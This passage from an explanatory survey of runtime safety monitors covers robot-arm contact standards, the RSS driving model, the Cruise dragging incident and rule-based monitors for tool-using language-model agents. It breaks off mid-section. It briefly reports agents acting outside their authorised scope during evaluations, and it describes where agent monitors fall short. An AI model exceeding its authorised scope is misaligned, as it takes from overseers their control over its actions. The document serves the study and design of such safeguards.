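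A limit on total risk also doesn't determine who bears that risk. The delivery robot with a 12% limit is allowed to be quick at one of its two crossings. If it always picks the same one, the people who cross there face twice the risk of the people at the other, even though the robot stays within its limit.

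## Robot arms that work beside people

Factories have traditionally kept robot arms behind fences, because an arm strong enough to lift a car door can kill somebody who walks into its path. Where a person and an arm share a workbench, something else has to protect the person. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published detailed rules for this in 2016, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. ISO (2025) moved most of them into the main standard for industrial robot installations, ISO 10218-2. The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot", because the same arm may be harmless when handling boxes of paper tissues but dangerous when handling hot metal bolts.

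Two of the rules can serve as the test in a runtime monitor. Speed and separation monitoring requires the arm to stop before anyone can reach it. Power and force limiting allows the arm to touch people, but only gently. Both rules treat a person only as a body with a position, a top speed and a tolerance for pressure.

### The protective distance

The distance rule extends the earlier calculation for a car and a pedestrian by adding the system's reaction time and an allowance for sensor errors. In simplified form, the required distance is

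S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C,

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed, T_r is the time that the sensors and controller take to react, T_s is the time the arm takes to stop, and B is the distance it covers while braking. C allows for sensor errors and for how far a hand can reach past a sensor before the sensor registers it.

Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second and the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then stops in 0.4 seconds.

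| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks until the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.8 |
| The arm moves before its brakes act | 1 × 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The arm brakes | given | 0.2 |
| Sensor error and reach | given | 0.2 |
| Total | | 1.3 |

The distance the person walks makes up more than half of the required distance, and it depends on how long the arm takes to stop. At half the speed, with the same brakes, the arm would stop in 0.2 seconds and 0.05 metres, and the required distance would fall to 0.78 metres. A monitor can therefore slow the arm as somebody comes closer and stop it only when necessary.

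The walking speed of 1.6 metres per second comes from ISO 13855, a general standard on where to place light curtains, pressure mats and similar safeguards. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), justifies its speeds by practical experience. It applies to people aged 14 and over and excludes running, jumping and falling. The speed for a reaching arm is 2 metres per second. According to the trade site Motion and Mechatronics, designers may use the walking speed instead if the arm speed gives a distance of more than half a metre, as long as the final distance is at least half a metre. This is probably because a hand can move faster than a walking body only over the length of an arm.

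Somebody running at 4 metres per second would need a protective distance of 2.5 metres. If the monitor reacts at 1.3 metres, and sensor error and reach take up 0.2 metres of that, the runner meets the arm after about 0.22 seconds, while it is still moving at 0.7 metres per second. Even if an employer forbids running, a worker who trips towards the arm can quickly exceed the 1.6 metres per second that the shorter distance assumes, since anything in free fall reaches that speed after dropping about 13 centimetres.

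### How hard a robot may press

Applying the second rule requires knowing how much pressure each part of the body can take. Most of the evidence comes from a University of Mainz experiment funded by DGUV, the German organisation for statutory accident insurance, and summarised in DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. A machine pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults with steadily increasing force, and the volunteers pressed a button when it began to hurt.

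Volunteers reported pain at widely different forces. At the chewing muscle in the jaw, the median was 15 newtons, about the weight of a 1.5-kilogram bag. A tenth of the volunteers reported pain at 9 newtons or less, and another tenth only at 26 or more. On the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons, with a tenth reporting pain at 35 or less and a tenth only at 102 or more. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact* reports similar tests on 40 healthy men, in which the pressure at one point on the body differed twentyfold between the most and least sensitive man.

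The 100 Mainz volunteers were between 18 and 66 years old, and 57 of them were men. Men had higher thresholds than women, and the 40 metal workers had higher thresholds than the other volunteers. Limits taken from this group may therefore be too high for a workplace with mostly female staff or no metal workers. DGUV cautions that the results do not readily transfer to people who are ill. The sample included no children, but the standard applies only where the public has no access and everyone present is a working adult.

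The standards writers had to choose one permitted value for each body point from this spread. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) mentions only that the standards work used specific values selected from the distribution. The 2016 specification used the 75th percentile for pressure, a limit at which about three in four of the volunteers would have felt some pain. Sparing nine people in ten would have required the 10th percentile, which for the finger pad is less than half the median pressure, and robots would have had to move more slowly.

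The case for the higher value is that pain starts well before injury. The Mainz team caused 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements. Some researchers thought that even the onset of pain was too strict a limit. *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research* (Demaitre, 2016) describes a German institute that was hitting volunteers to find less restrictive limits for robots. The experiments can show how much force hurts or bruises different people, but not how much pain an employer may expose workers to or how many workers may feel it.

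The Mainz probe pressed slowly, as an arm does when it traps a hand against a table. An arm that hits a person who is free to move away delivers a short blow instead. DGUV (2019) describes later tests that increased each kind of load until the volunteer felt slight pain. It also cites earlier findings that people tolerate considerably more force in an impact than in a clamp. A monitor that can distinguish impacts from clamping can therefore let the arm move faster.

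### A shield around a learned arm

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) built a shield for a six-joint arm that shares a table with a worker. The shield enforces the distance rule by calculating where the arm and the worker could be, instead of using a single distance.

The learned policy chooses a new target for the joints every 200 milliseconds. The shield runs every 4 milliseconds, so it can interrupt an action that looked safe when it began. At each check, it takes the next short piece of the planned motion and adds a complete stop to the end, as the car's monitor did when it simulated braking. The arm brakes along the path it was already following.

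The shield then computes the person's reachable set, which is all the space any part of the body could occupy before the arm stops. It assumes that no body joint moves faster than 2 metres per second, and that a motion-capture system or similar sensor measures the joints' positions within a known error. With Thumm and Althoff's settings, a robot joint at full speed needs about 0.23 seconds to stop. In that time the person's wrist could travel 45 centimetres in any direction, so the shield treats all of that space as possibly occupied.

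To make the check fast, the program encloses each body part and each moving section of the arm in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. If no human capsule overlaps a robot capsule at any time before the arm stops, the motion may go ahead. Otherwise the arm carries out the last stopping motion that passed the check. Each check takes about half a millisecond on a laptop.

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, using a motion-capture recording of a person who walks up to the table and works with a wrench. They randomly shifted the person's position and timing in each run. In the first experiment, the arm had to reach random positions, some of which the person blocked.

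| How the run ended | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous collision | about 20% | 0% |
| Reached the target, at the end of training | about 65% | about 65% |
| Person walked into the stopped arm | not reported | about 10% |
| Ran out of time | not reported | about 25% |

Training took 6,000 runs, so an unshielded arm would have hit the person about 1,200 times before it finished learning. Heavy penalties for collisions did not help. In the second experiment, the person always stood on the shortest route to the target. The unshielded arm hit the person in nearly every run during the first half of training and in about a quarter of runs later. It never learned to reach the target, whereas the shielded arm learned to go around the person.

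The recorded person could not flinch, step aside or wait for the arm to pass. This does not weaken the safety proof, which covers every movement below the speed limit, but the success rates could be quite different with a person who reacts. The zero in the table also excludes cases where the person walks into the stopped arm, which Thumm and Althoff count as "safe collisions" regardless of how the person feels about them.

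### Allowing contact without injury

A robot arm that always stops before contact cannot hand a person a screwdriver. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for training such robots, therefore gives the shield a second mode, in which the arm slows to 5 millimetres per second before it can touch a person. This makes contact painless, but at that speed the last 5 centimetres of a handover would take 10 seconds.

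*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) limits the arm's kinetic energy instead of slowing it to a very low speed. Its SARA shield still computes reachable sets and keeps a verified stop ready. Before rejecting a motion because the sets overlap, the shield checks whether the part of the arm that might hit the person would carry too much kinetic energy for the part of the body it might hit. Kinetic energy grows with the square of the speed, so halving the speed cuts it to a quarter.

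The permitted energy depends on whether the arm could trap the person. In experiments that Thumm and colleagues cite, serious skin injuries from free impacts occurred only at 5 to 20 times the speed that caused them in clamped contacts. The shield rules out clamping against a wall or table if any one of these conditions holds:

- the body part cannot reach the surface in time
- the gap between the arm and the surface stays wider than the body part
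- every part of the arm is moving away from the surface

The last condition must hold for the whole arm, because an arm can pull its nearest point back from a wall while another point swings towards it. The shield makes similar checks for a hand caught between two sections of the arm. It also combines body parts that might be trapped together, since two stacked hands need a wider gap than one.

For the width of a body part, the shield uses the 95th percentile from a table of human measurements. This relies on someone telling the system when a particularly large person works next to the arm. If nobody does, that worker could be trapped in a gap that the monitor classifies as wide enough, and the arm would then move at the speed allowed for free impacts.

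Two of the shield's other assumptions are questionable. One is that no body part moves faster than 1.6 metres per second, although ISO 13855 and the 2022 shield both use 2 for arms. During a stop of a quarter of a second, a hand at the higher speed would travel 10 centimetres further than the monitor calculates. The other is that people do not actively move into a painful contact. If the robot arm is moving at 0.5 metres per second and a worker swings a hand into it at 1.6, their relative speed is 2.1, and the same moving mass delivers almost 18 times the energy that the monitor checked.

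Thumm and colleagues report that contacts in their experiments stayed below the injury limits and that the arm worked considerably faster than under earlier methods. They also argue that the simple methods in the final draft of the 2025 standard do not guarantee safety. One of those methods treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe, but a heavy robot can exceed the force limits even at that speed, and a sharp tool can cut. Another assumes that the effective mass in a collision is half the robot's total mass, but the effective mass depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the impact.

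### What the monitor can ignore

These monitors cannot always distinguish a worker reaching for the screwdriver in the gripper from one reaching past it to wipe the table. Neither shield estimates what the worker intends or whether she has noticed the arm. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, criticise control engineering for relying on rigid models of people that ignore context and often make machines overcautious. Beside a robot arm, though, a rigid model has the advantage that a limit on how fast a worker's wrist can move holds whatever she intends, and engineers can check that limit by filming and timing people's movements.

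The monitor also has no input for consent or preference. The distance rule prevents handovers even when the worker wants them, and the contact rule permits any sufficiently gentle bump, whether or not she objects. Whoever designs the workstation decides which rule applies, so a worker who doesn't want to be touched at all has to raise that with her employer. Neither rule counts it as harm if a fast arm startles her or makes her nervous all day.

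Stopping is usually an acceptable fallback because the arm is bolted down and carries nobody, and an unnecessary stop loses only production time. The main exception is when a person is already trapped, because an arm that stops and holds its position keeps pressing on them. The energy check limits only the initial impact, and Thumm and colleagues leave releasing a trapped person to a separate mechanism.

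The 2025 standard also excludes many of the machines for which stopping would be a poor fallback. ISO lists medical robots, prosthetics and machines that lift or carry people among the excluded uses. For example, a machine moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair needs to finish the movement rather than stop halfway.

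## Automated cars: a safe-distance rule and a fallback that injured a pedestrian

A robot arm can stop when a worker comes too close, but a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident, rather than one that is never in an accident. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), limits the acceleration that a driving policy may request. The policy can be learned, and they suggest training it by reinforcement learning.

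The three, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, wanted an alternative to proving safety by mileage. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and every change to the planning software would require starting again. As with other runtime monitors, a proof about the limits still holds after such changes. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later paper on the model, calls RSS a "safety seal" on the car's decisions.

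### The following distance

The basic rule is not to hit the car in front. The worst case that RSS considers is that the front car brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating, and that the rear car then brakes only gently. The gap must be at least

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. The rear car is sure to brake at b_r or harder, and the front car will brake at b_f at most.

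Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the response time is 1 second, a is 2 m/s² and b_f is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21 metres before it brakes and reaches 22 metres per second. If it is sure to brake at 4 m/s² or more, it needs up to another 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be at least 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. If the rear car is sure to brake at 6 m/s² or more, the required gap shrinks to 36.3 metres.

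When the gap becomes too short, the rear car must begin braking at b_r or harder within the response time, and keep doing so until the gap is safe or the car has stopped. A stopped car may not set off while the gap is unsafe. The proof is much like the one for the car and the wall, with this braking as the fallback. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the following-distance part with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. It also uses that part to derive monitors that detect when a simulated car departs from the model.

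RSS calculates a safe sideways distance in a similar way, and two cars are in danger only if both distances are too short. In heavy traffic, the monitor calculates the limit for each neighbour separately and applies the strictest. This works because no rule requires a car to speed up. A rule to accelerate away from a tailgater could conflict with the rule to brake for the car ahead, and the monitor would then have to assess all the cars together.

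Two further rules cover other people's mistakes. Right of way is "given, not taken", so a car with a green light must still brake for one stuck in the junction. A car that can avoid an accident without causing another must do so, even if somebody else created the danger.

### Who decides what is reasonable

A manufacturer can test the minimum braking its own car will achieve, but the formula also needs a maximum for the unknown car in front, which has to be assumed. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the safe gap in the first example rises from 56.5 to 61.5 metres. A rear car that kept 56.5 metres could, in the worst case, hit the front car at 6.3 metres per second without having broken any rule.

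If the designer assumed that the front car might stop dead, the gap would have to be 81.5 metres, or about four seconds of travel. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption because traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the values, which determine what every driver may assume about the others, and would allow different values for robotic cars and for wet or icy roads. IEEE 2846, an engineering standard from 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that such models should make but does not fix the numbers. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line that RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

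The assumptions about pedestrians are more questionable. For a pedestrian standing in a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s². She could move 25 centimetres while speeding up and 25 more while stopping, so the car must be able to stop at least 50 centimetres from where she was standing. For someone running at 10 kilometres an hour, the same arithmetic gives about 5 metres (the paper says roughly 15). Both calculations assume that the pedestrian will notice the car and stop, and neither has an input for whether she is looking.

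When pedestrians have a red light at a crossing, RSS lets the car drive past at normal speed on the assumption that somebody waiting on the pavement will stay there. If she steps out while the car still has room to stop, it must brake. If she steps out later and the car hits her, the car is not responsible under RSS. RSS also lets the car drive on the assumption that a child hidden behind a parked car will not run into its path.

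RSS can therefore be criticized from both sides, because worst-case assumptions bring traffic to a halt and reasonable ones fail when somebody behaves unreasonably. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that human drivers already rely on such assumptions, that an overcautious car would confuse the drivers around it, and that the duty to avoid other people's accidents adds further protection. They also prove that there would be no collisions if everyone followed the rules. *Vision Zero* repeats that the model is meant to allow agile driving, and makes its guarantee conditional on everyone complying.

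This is a good answer to the charge that RSS would stall traffic, but a weaker one to the worry about unreasonable people. A child who runs into the road has not agreed to any rules, and her injuries are no less serious if the car is found not responsible. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, analyses a crash that began with a driver who broke the rules, and argues that a robotaxi must expect dangerous events that it did not cause and respond reasonably to the vast majority of them.

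### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along the street, Cruise (2024) released an investigation it had commissioned, including a partly redacted technical review by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman later combined the investigation's timelines. The table gives the main events, with times in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

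| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crossing on the far side of a junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane. The car has been accelerating towards the crossing and is doing about 13.5 mph. |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
| −2.9 | A Nissan in that lane hits her at 21.7 mph without braking. |
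| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer to the right. |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her. |
| 1.78 | It stops. |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath. |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet (6 metres) further on. |

The Cruise car, which carried no passengers, had been tracking the pedestrian for more than 30 seconds when the Nissan hit her. Almost two seconds before the impact, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the planning software checked only whether either of them would cross the car's own path. RSS also compares each road user only with the car it protects. As she tumbled over the Nissan, the software kept losing track of her. The car finally braked because it detected something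 unidentified in the road ahead.

Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman cites a calculation elsewhere in the same review, which found that the car would have avoided contact if it had braked the moment she landed in the lane. At 18.4 mph, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 4.2 of the 6.6 metres available, which leaves less than 0.3 seconds to detect her and apply the brakes. The Cruise car took about half a second just to issue the braking command. Most human drivers need up to 1.5 seconds to respond even to an obvious hazard, so a human driver would almost certainly have hit her too, unless the Nissan's collision had already prompted them to brake.

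The dragging is much less disputed. Even the Cruise review accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

The car drove on because its software got the pedestrian's position wrong. The collision detector located impacts from the positions of tracked objects just before contact. By then the car's own body hid most of her from the lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses. Only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was still in view, so the detector placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a pull-over into the outermost lane.

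The car had stopped recognising her as a pedestrian, but this made no difference because the detector treated any object that was not a vehicle as a person. The missing information was her position. A mislabelled lane edge in the map then made things worse. The car was already in the outermost lane and had nowhere further to go, but because of the error the software did not accept the place as a proper stop.

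During the pullover the car reached 7.7 mph. A side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not track them. The car stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. Koopman writes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reports that she survived with severe injuries.

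### Pulling over needs more knowledge than staying put

Cruise's engineers had included the pullover to make the car safer. The industry calls this a minimal-risk manoeuvre, and the stable, stopped state in which it ends a minimal risk condition. Koopman warns that the name is misleading, because the standard definition does not require the risk to be minimal. Still, there are good reasons to pull over, since a car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind or hold up an ambulance. San Francisco officials had already clashed with Cruise over cars that obstructed emergency crews.

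The pullover, like MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, did what its designers intended in response to a false reading. MCAS had a faulty sensor, but the Cruise review found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The car's sensors worked but could not detect a person where she was.

Whether a fallback is safe therefore depends on the monitor's information about where people are. A stopped car can stay stopped without that information, but before it pulls over, its monitor must establish that nobody is in front of it, beside it or underneath it. The RSS rule that a stopped car may not set off while somebody is too close would have ruled out the pullover if the monitor had located the pedestrian. When a designer lets the monitor choose between fallbacks, as Cruise did, safety also depends on the information used to make that choice.

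Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from a remote operator before it moved again, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* makes the same suggestion. In Simplex terms, this is a latched fallback that a person has to release. It would probably have worked here. Remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds, and one of them later described seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Waiting would also have caused little disruption, since Cruise counted this as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. But waiting would not have freed her, just as stopping a robot arm does not free a worker it has trapped.

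The recall document published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, identifies the choice of fallback as the defect. After certain collisions, the software could make the car pull over when it should have stayed where it was. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, accusing the company of failing to disclose the pullover. More than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian before the company met officials on 3 October. In those meetings, Cruise staff relied on a video to show the dragging and did not mention it aloud, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the whole recording.

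Regulators have since taken different approaches to the fallback manoeuvre. US federal safety standards did not prescribe one in 2025, and NHTSA relied on recalls and mandatory crash reports, which it continued to require under an amended order that June. UN Regulation 157, which many countries outside the United States apply to automated lane keeping, requires the car to slow down within its lane and aim for no more than 4 m/s² of braking. In California, a law that took effect in July 2026 requires driverless cars to have a voice link between emergency crews at the scene and a remote operator. A firefighter could use the link to report that someone is trapped, but the report would have come too late to prevent a movement that began a twentieth of a second after the car stopped.

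### Monitors for perception

RSS gets its list of nearby objects from perception software, which can miss some of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address this with at least two independent sensing systems, each meant to detect every object. If each system missed a dangerous object about once in 32,000 hours, both would miss one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But darkness or heavy rain can affect several sensors at once.

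Another approach is to apply Simplex to perception. An earlier design called Perception Simplex pairs a learned vision system with a simple lidar program that groups laser reflections into solid objects. The program cannot distinguish a person from a bin, but engineers can prove when it will detect that something is there. An obstacle of height y at distance x is certain to be detected if

y ≥ kx + b,

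where k and b depend on the sensor and the program.

This condition determines a safe speed. Suppose k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 m, values invented for illustration. The condition then guarantees detection of an obstacle half a metre high within 30 m. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² can stop within that distance if it is travelling at up to 15 m/s. For a person lying in the road, 25 cm high at the tallest point, the guaranteed range is only 5 m and the safe speed is 5 m/s. The guarantee therefore depends on the smallest obstacle the designer decides to include.

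Perception Simplex brakes to a full stop if the learned system misses an obstacle that the lidar program has found. It also brakes for harmless objects beside the car's path, because the lidar program has no information about where the lanes are. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces these false alarms by letting the monitor use the learned system's estimate of the lanes. The monitor brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and does not respond to anything further away.

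Safety standards normally keep unverified information out of a monitor. Bansal and colleagues allow it only if the function that supplies it neither sends data to the function being checked nor receives data from it. Lane detection meets this condition because the obstacle detector does not use its output. A program that prepares images for the obstacle detector would not meet it, because a single fault in that program could cause errors in both the detector and its monitor.

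They tested the designs in a driving simulator, running each combination of design and obstacle position ten times. To imitate a missed detection, they recorded the learned driver's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present.

| Design | Runs with a collision, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
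| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Neither monitored design completed a route when the obstacle was in the car's own lane, because the experiment ended once the car stopped. In a second simulator, Bansal and colleagues had the monitor report the missed obstacle to the planner, which could then propose a new path before the monitor intervened. The car completed 29 of 39 runs, usually by changing lanes early enough. The monitor still checked each new path and would have braked if the path had failed the check.

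When lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, the extra information makes Synergistic Simplex more likely than Perception Simplex to produce a faulty plan. If each fault has a 50% chance of spreading at every step where it could, the paper's formulas give a 75% chance that the car's final plan is faulty with the learned driver alone, 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex and 50% with Perception Simplex. Bansal and colleagues respond that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, and that neither design guarantees anything in that case. But joint failures may be more common than they would be if the two kinds of detection were independent. In their test system, a single neural network produced both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so one bad input could corrupt both.

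The guarantee also assumes working sensors and obstacles that stand still or move away from the car, which excludes a pedestrian crossing the road. The pedestrian in San Francisco was standing in the lane next to the Cruise car's in the last seconds before the Nissan hit her. Under the new lane rule, a monitor would then have released the throttle but not braked. Bansal and colleagues leave people and vehicles that cross the car's path as an open problem.

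## Monitors for language-model agents that use tools

A language model becomes an agent when the software around it lets it act as well as write. The model requests an action through a tool call, a message in a fixed format that names a function and gives its arguments, such as "cancel reservation" and a booking number. The software carries out the call and returns the result, and the model chooses its next action. In runtime assurance terms, the language model is the primary controller, a tool call is a command, and the plant is everything the calls can change, including files, bank accounts, bookings and cloud servers.

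Language-model agents that use tools sometimes exceed their instructions. OpenAI (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026) and Anthropic (in a July 2026 disclosure) both reported that their agents had acted outside the authorised scope during evaluations.

### What changes when the plant is software

The software that executes tool calls can hold each one and check it first, as a Simplex monitor does. It also has more time than a car's monitor. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) reports average checking times below 3 milliseconds in agent runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds. The no-bypass rule also works here, provided the agent never holds the passwords. In the cloud-server design in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), only the component that verifies approvals can change anything.

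A monitor for a car can calculate the car's next position from its speed and acceleration, but a monitor for a language-model agent has no equation to predict what will follow from an email to a customer. The agent's commands are also harder to interpret, because a call that runs a program can contain a deletion anywhere in the program's code.

Harm may also go unnoticed for a long time. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested an agent that handled bookings for a simulated airline. Its cancellation tool accepted any existing booking, even if the airline's policy didn't allow the cancellation. In 78% of the agent's failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error, so a real traveller might not find out until they got to the airport.

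### Rules that run before each call

AgentSpec is a small language for writing rules about an agent's actions. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's main example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. The other possible responses are to stop the task, carry out a substitute action, or have the language model reconsider.

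Wang and colleagues tested the rules on an agent that controlled a household robot. Without the rules, the agent completed between 15% and 79% of the hazardous tasks in nine of ten categories, and with them it completed none. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rules had been written from descriptions of the hazards in the test, so the result is little evidence of how well they would work on hazards that nobody has described.

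In a second test, an agent received instructions to write and run risky programs. AgentSpec held 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run. Wang and colleagues inspected the held programs and judged 58 of them harmless, so about one alarm in six was false, even though every instruction was meant to be risky.

Rules can also help an agent complete its tasks. Reddy and colleagues wrote four checks for their airline agent, each comparing a proposed call with the booking database. With these checks, a cheap model completed 42.0% of tasks correctly, up from 29.6%, and a repeat with different random seeds gave almost the same gain. Nearly all of the improvement came from one check, on whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, which correctly blocked 161 calls across the runs and made no wrong blocks. The check on baggage changes blocked 42 calls, 40 of which were legitimate.

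*ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a deterministic rule may be incorrect or incomplete. The baggage check would always give the same answer to the same call, but nearly all of its refusals were wrong.

A monitor must also apply its rules to facts that the agent cannot invent. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks that use only tool results and the user's messages, and ignores the model's own claims. Users can also be wrong or dishonest. In one airline task, a customer made false claims about a booking to get a cancellation that the policy forbade. The agents handled the task correctly in at most 1 of 16 runs without the checks and in all 16 with them, because the eligibility check read the database instead of relying on the customer.

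If one of the airline checks crashed, the tool call went ahead. Reddy and colleagues chose this setting to avoid accidentally blocking legitimate calls. A Simplex designer would reject it, because an unchecked call may be dangerous, so a guarantee requires blocking it.

Writing the rules takes skilled labour, and language models can only partly take it over. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the AgentSpec rules, the rules caught 87% of the risky programs. Some covered only the sensitive files named in the examples, and one rule meant to prevent harmful spills blocked all pouring, including watering a houseplant. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports a benchmark in which only 25% to 34% of translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning.

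### What a monitor can check without knowing what anyone wants

Many useful checks need only a record of what the agent has done and a list of what it is allowed to do, not a model of people.

| Check | What the monitor compares | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The tool and account with a list of those the agent may use | An authorised call that nobody wanted |
| Scope | The file, booking or customer with the limits of the task | Damage within those limits |
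| Spending | The amount, plus everything already spent, with a budget | A small payment that the person couldn't spare |
| Reversibility | The call with a list of actions that nobody can undo | Harm that happens before anyone reverses the call |

The running total in the spending check is essential. A limit of $200 per transfer would allow twenty transfers of $100, or $2,000.

Extending Wang and colleagues' transfer example shows where these checks stop working. Suppose a woman has a son and a plumber who are both called Bob. On Monday she tells her agent to send Bob $100 for his birthday, and the agent sends the money to her son. On Friday she tells it to send Bob $100 for mending the boiler, and the agent again picks her son's account.

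The two calls are identical. Each uses a permitted tool and a known account, stays within the budget, and goes to a family member, so the rule doesn't require confirmation. Monday's call did what she wanted, but Friday's left the plumber unpaid. If the agent had chosen the plumber's account on Friday, the rule would have required confirmation. The difference is in her request, which none of the four checks uses. To distinguish the calls, a monitor would have to work out whom she meant, which requires some model of the user.

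### Bounding the risk from an agent's logs

A rule that examines one tool call at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes a shield that limits the probability of irreversible harm over a whole task. The shield is like those for reinforcement learning, but Baheri and Wei estimate the plant's behaviour from the logs that agents already keep.

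An engineer first defines the state as the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent can write files, whether it is in a protected folder, and whether it has confirmation for a change. The engineer then sorts the possible tool calls into a finite list of types and identifies the states that count as irreversible harm. The HALT action is always available and hands the task to a person.

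For each state and type of call, the engineer also lists every state that could follow. The logs supply the probabilities. Since any log is finite, the method allows for all probabilities within a certain distance of the observed frequencies:

β = √((2/n) · ln((2ᵏ − 2)·R/δ)).

Here n is the number of logged uses counted in the estimate, k is the number of possible next states, R is the number of state-and-call pairs whose outcome is uncertain, and δ is the accepted chance that the logs are misleading. The engineer must fix n before looking at the logs, because otherwise the influence of earlier outcomes on the agent's behavior could bias the estimate. A pair with fewer than n logged uses gets no estimate, and the method allows any probabilities for its next states.

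Suppose there are two possible next states, 100 uncertain pairs and δ = 0.05. If a call never caused harm in 1,000 logged uses, β is 0.129. The method then moves half of that probability from the safest outcome to the worst, so it allows for the call causing harm up to 6.4% of the time. This figure falls to 3.2% after 4,000 harmless uses, and it is 100% for a call with no logged uses.

The worst-case risk over a task then follows by working backwards. With no calls left, the risk V₀ is 1 in a harmful state and 0 elsewhere. With k calls left (k now counts calls), it is

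Vₖ(s) = max Σ q(s′)·Vₖ₋₁(s′).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is taken over every permitted call and every set of probabilities q consistent with the logs. If the risk at the starting state exceeds the budget, the program forbids one call in one state, favoring calls that the task rarely needs, and recalculates the risk. Forbidding everything except HALT always brings the risk to zero, so the search always finds a set of permitted calls that meets the budget, although it may leave the agent unable to do anything.

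The result holds, with confidence 1 − δ, for every controller that the shield restricts to permitted calls. A company can therefore replace its language model without collecting new logs, as long as the tools, permissions and definition of harm stay the same.

### How much the logs can establish

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid with known probabilities, where they could calculate the true risk. For one shield, the certified upper bound on risk was 7.2%, and the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. Across 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, the true risk never exceeded the certified bound.

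They then built a small simulated file system and logged 4,000 runs of a competent scripted agent that never did anything harmful. The table compares their shield with four others built from the same logs, at a risk budget of 5%.

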